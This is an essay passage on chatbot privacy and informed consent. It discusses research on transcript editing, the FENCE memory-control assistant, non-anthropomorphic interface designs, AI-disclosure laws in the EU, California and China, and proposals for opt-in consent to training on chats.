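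People who used the software removed 41.2% of the identifying details in their transcripts. Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more identifying details than before, since some expanded on their answers. Neither kind of editing significantly reduced the quality of the interviews. Despite this difference in identifying details, the groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy.

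The editing also hid information from fewer recipients than people might have supposed. The interviewer ran on OpenAI's models, which had processed every answer before anyone could edit it, so the edits changed only what the researchers would receive. When the researchers then asked the two editing groups for permission to keep the original transcripts as well, everyone agreed. The promise of confidentiality may have satisfied them, but it is hard to treat the deletions as a considered decision about who should know their names if they were willing to share the originals a few minutes later.

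### Choosing in advance what a chatbot may remember

Xu and colleagues' experimental assistant, FENCE, lets people decide what to keep out of its memory before they disclose anything. It lists 15 categories of information, including health, finances and emotional vulnerability, and excludes all of them from memory unless the user changes the selection. When a message falls into one of these categories, FENCE shows a banner with the category and a notice that the conversation stays out of the AI's memory. By default, the conversation also disappears after 24 hours.

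Fifteen people did the same task in FENCE and in a version with ordinary memory controls, in varying order. The researchers asked them to assume they did not want the assistant to keep what they had told it. In the ordinary version, only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget or delete the information, as they might have asked a person.

Twelve of the 15 participants found the assistant's memory easier to understand with FENCE, and the median rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5. The biggest improvement was in understanding why the assistant had or had not saved something. Ratings of trust and usability rose too. Mental effort fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

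This is encouraging, because people did not have to look for the explanation, which appeared next to the message it concerned. But the researchers asked people how well they understood and did not test their understanding. A participant could give FENCE the top rating while believing that no company would receive a protected message. The assistant actually sends it to Google's Gemini model to produce a reply. Xu and colleagues deliberately did not design FENCE to protect against model training, access by company staff or data breaches. One participant said the protected version felt "much safer", which is accurate about memory but not about those other risks.

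The banner is also only as reliable as the software that triggers it. In a separate test, the model that sorts messages for FENCE missed about 18% of the category labels that human reviewers had assigned. Because FENCE excludes whole conversations, one mention of a symptom could also keep months of useful, unrelated context out of memory.

Feeling safer can lead people to reveal more. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether people become more willing to disclose sensitive information when they feel in control of its release. They warn that the extra disclosure can leave people more vulnerable than they were without the control. One student who used the privacy panel opted out of training and switched off memory, then stopped masking details because the company had promised not to train on them. The student was right about the setting but may have misjudged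 who could see the text, since opting out of training at OpenAI does not stop employees from reading a chat to investigate abuse.

A company could reduce this risk by stating beside each control what the control doesn't change. The addition can be short, as in "Memory is off. Staff may still read this chat." But companies have little reason to add the second sentence voluntarily, because it makes the first less reassuring.

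### Interfaces that look less like a person

A designer could change a humanlike interface itself instead of adding warnings to it. *Beyond Anthropomorphism: a Spectrum of Interface Metaphors for LLMs* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) points out that people type to a chatbot in the same kind of window they use to text friends, and that Claude's reminder that it is an AI and can make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen. The paper proposes alternatives ranging from "anti-anthropomorphism", which exposes how the system works, to "hyper-anthropomorphism", which exaggerates the human resemblance until it becomes uncomfortable.

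Their examples include a music generator in the form of a boombox and an artificial parrot that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that language models imitate speech. They also designed animations that illustrate what a model is doing while the user waits for an answer.

The proposal would make chatbots harder to use, which So and colleagues accept. They acknowledge that unfamiliar metaphors may complicate people's mental models, but argue that some friction encourages users to think critically. They have not tested their designs on users. The drawbacks would also vary by design. An animation that plays while someone is already waiting takes no extra time, whereas a deliberately unsettling interface could put off people who rely on the chatbot because they find typing or reading difficult.

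For consent, much depends on what the new metaphor reveals. Comparing the chatbot to a parrot may show the user with diabetes that it doesn't understand her, but she may still have no idea who reads her messages. So and colleagues also want interfaces to reveal the human labor behind AI, including the work of people who label data. That would at least challenge the belief that no person is involved. Comparing a chat to a letter sent to a company might work better still, because people know that any of several employees may open the letter, file it or pass it to another department. A chat screen that looked like correspondence with a company would be less charming than one that looks like a conversation with a friend, but it would give users a more accurate idea of where their messages go.

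### What the law makes chatbots disclose

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure that people know they are talking to software. The table separates that duty from rules about data.

| Rule | Telling users "this is an AI" | Rules about data in the same measure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (applies from August 2, 2026) | Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | No duty to explain what happens to an ordinary chat |
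| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 (in force since January 1, 2026) | Operators must disclose it if a reasonable person could think the chatbot was human; users known to be minors also get a reminder at least every three hours | No duty to explain what happens to a chat |
| China's draft measures on humanlike AI services (December 2025) | Providers must tell users prominently, with further reminders at certain points, such as first use | Separate consent for training on users' conversations; limits on giving them to others; a way to delete them |

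These reminders have purposes other than informed consent. They protect people who think a human is writing to them, and California's lawmakers were particularly concerned about children and users at risk of suicide. A reminder could also interrupt someone who is losing track of the difference between an AI companion and a person.

A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is software does little for a user who already knows this but is wrong about what happens to her chats, because it does not mention reviewers, advertising or retention. If she believes that no employee can read her chats, she could see the reminder for a year without learning otherwise.

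Other laws do require companies to explain their use of data. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people why it is collecting their data, who will receive it, and how long it will keep it or how it will decide that. California's general privacy law requires the companies it covers to disclose similar facts. But companies usually put these facts in a privacy policy, while the AI reminder, which tells most users something they already know, appears more prominently in the conversation.

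Lawmakers could require a short data notice in the same place, such as "Our staff may read some chats. We keep this one until you delete it." People would probably learn to ignore it if it appeared every three hours, as they do with other repeated messages. It would be more useful when something changed or was about to matter, such as when a user first mentioned her health or an earlier chat influenced an ad. The students' experience with the privacy panel suggests that timing matters and that any explanation has to fit into the part of the screen people use.

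### Requiring opt-in

China's draft combines the AI reminder with an opt-in rule for training. King and colleagues want US lawmakers to require opt-in consent for training on chats. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for private messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and intended recipients read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. An AI assistant built into the app can break this protection if it sends the text elsewhere for processing.

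Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps should generally stay off until users turn them on, and that no one should train shared models on encrypted messages. They also say that a provider should not call its service end-to-end encrypted without qualification if, by default, a third party can use the messages for AI. The last recommendation directly addresses misunderstanding, because it makes what a company may say about its service depend on who receives the data.

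They warn that meaningful opt-in is complicated. A company has to decide how much one agreement covers, how to make it clear and easy to refuse, and how people can manage their choice over time. Messaging adds the problem of group consent, since one member of a family chat who asks an assistant for a summary may send it everyone else's messages.

An opt-in rule alone would not help users understand how a company uses their data. One student in the panel study said "I would opt out of this" on first seeing the training setting, then read ChatGPT's description of it and left it on. A company could put the same persuasive description beside a setting that is off by default. Users who turned it on because the description left something out would be no better informed than they are now. The rule would still protect people who never look at the setting, because their chats would stay out of training.
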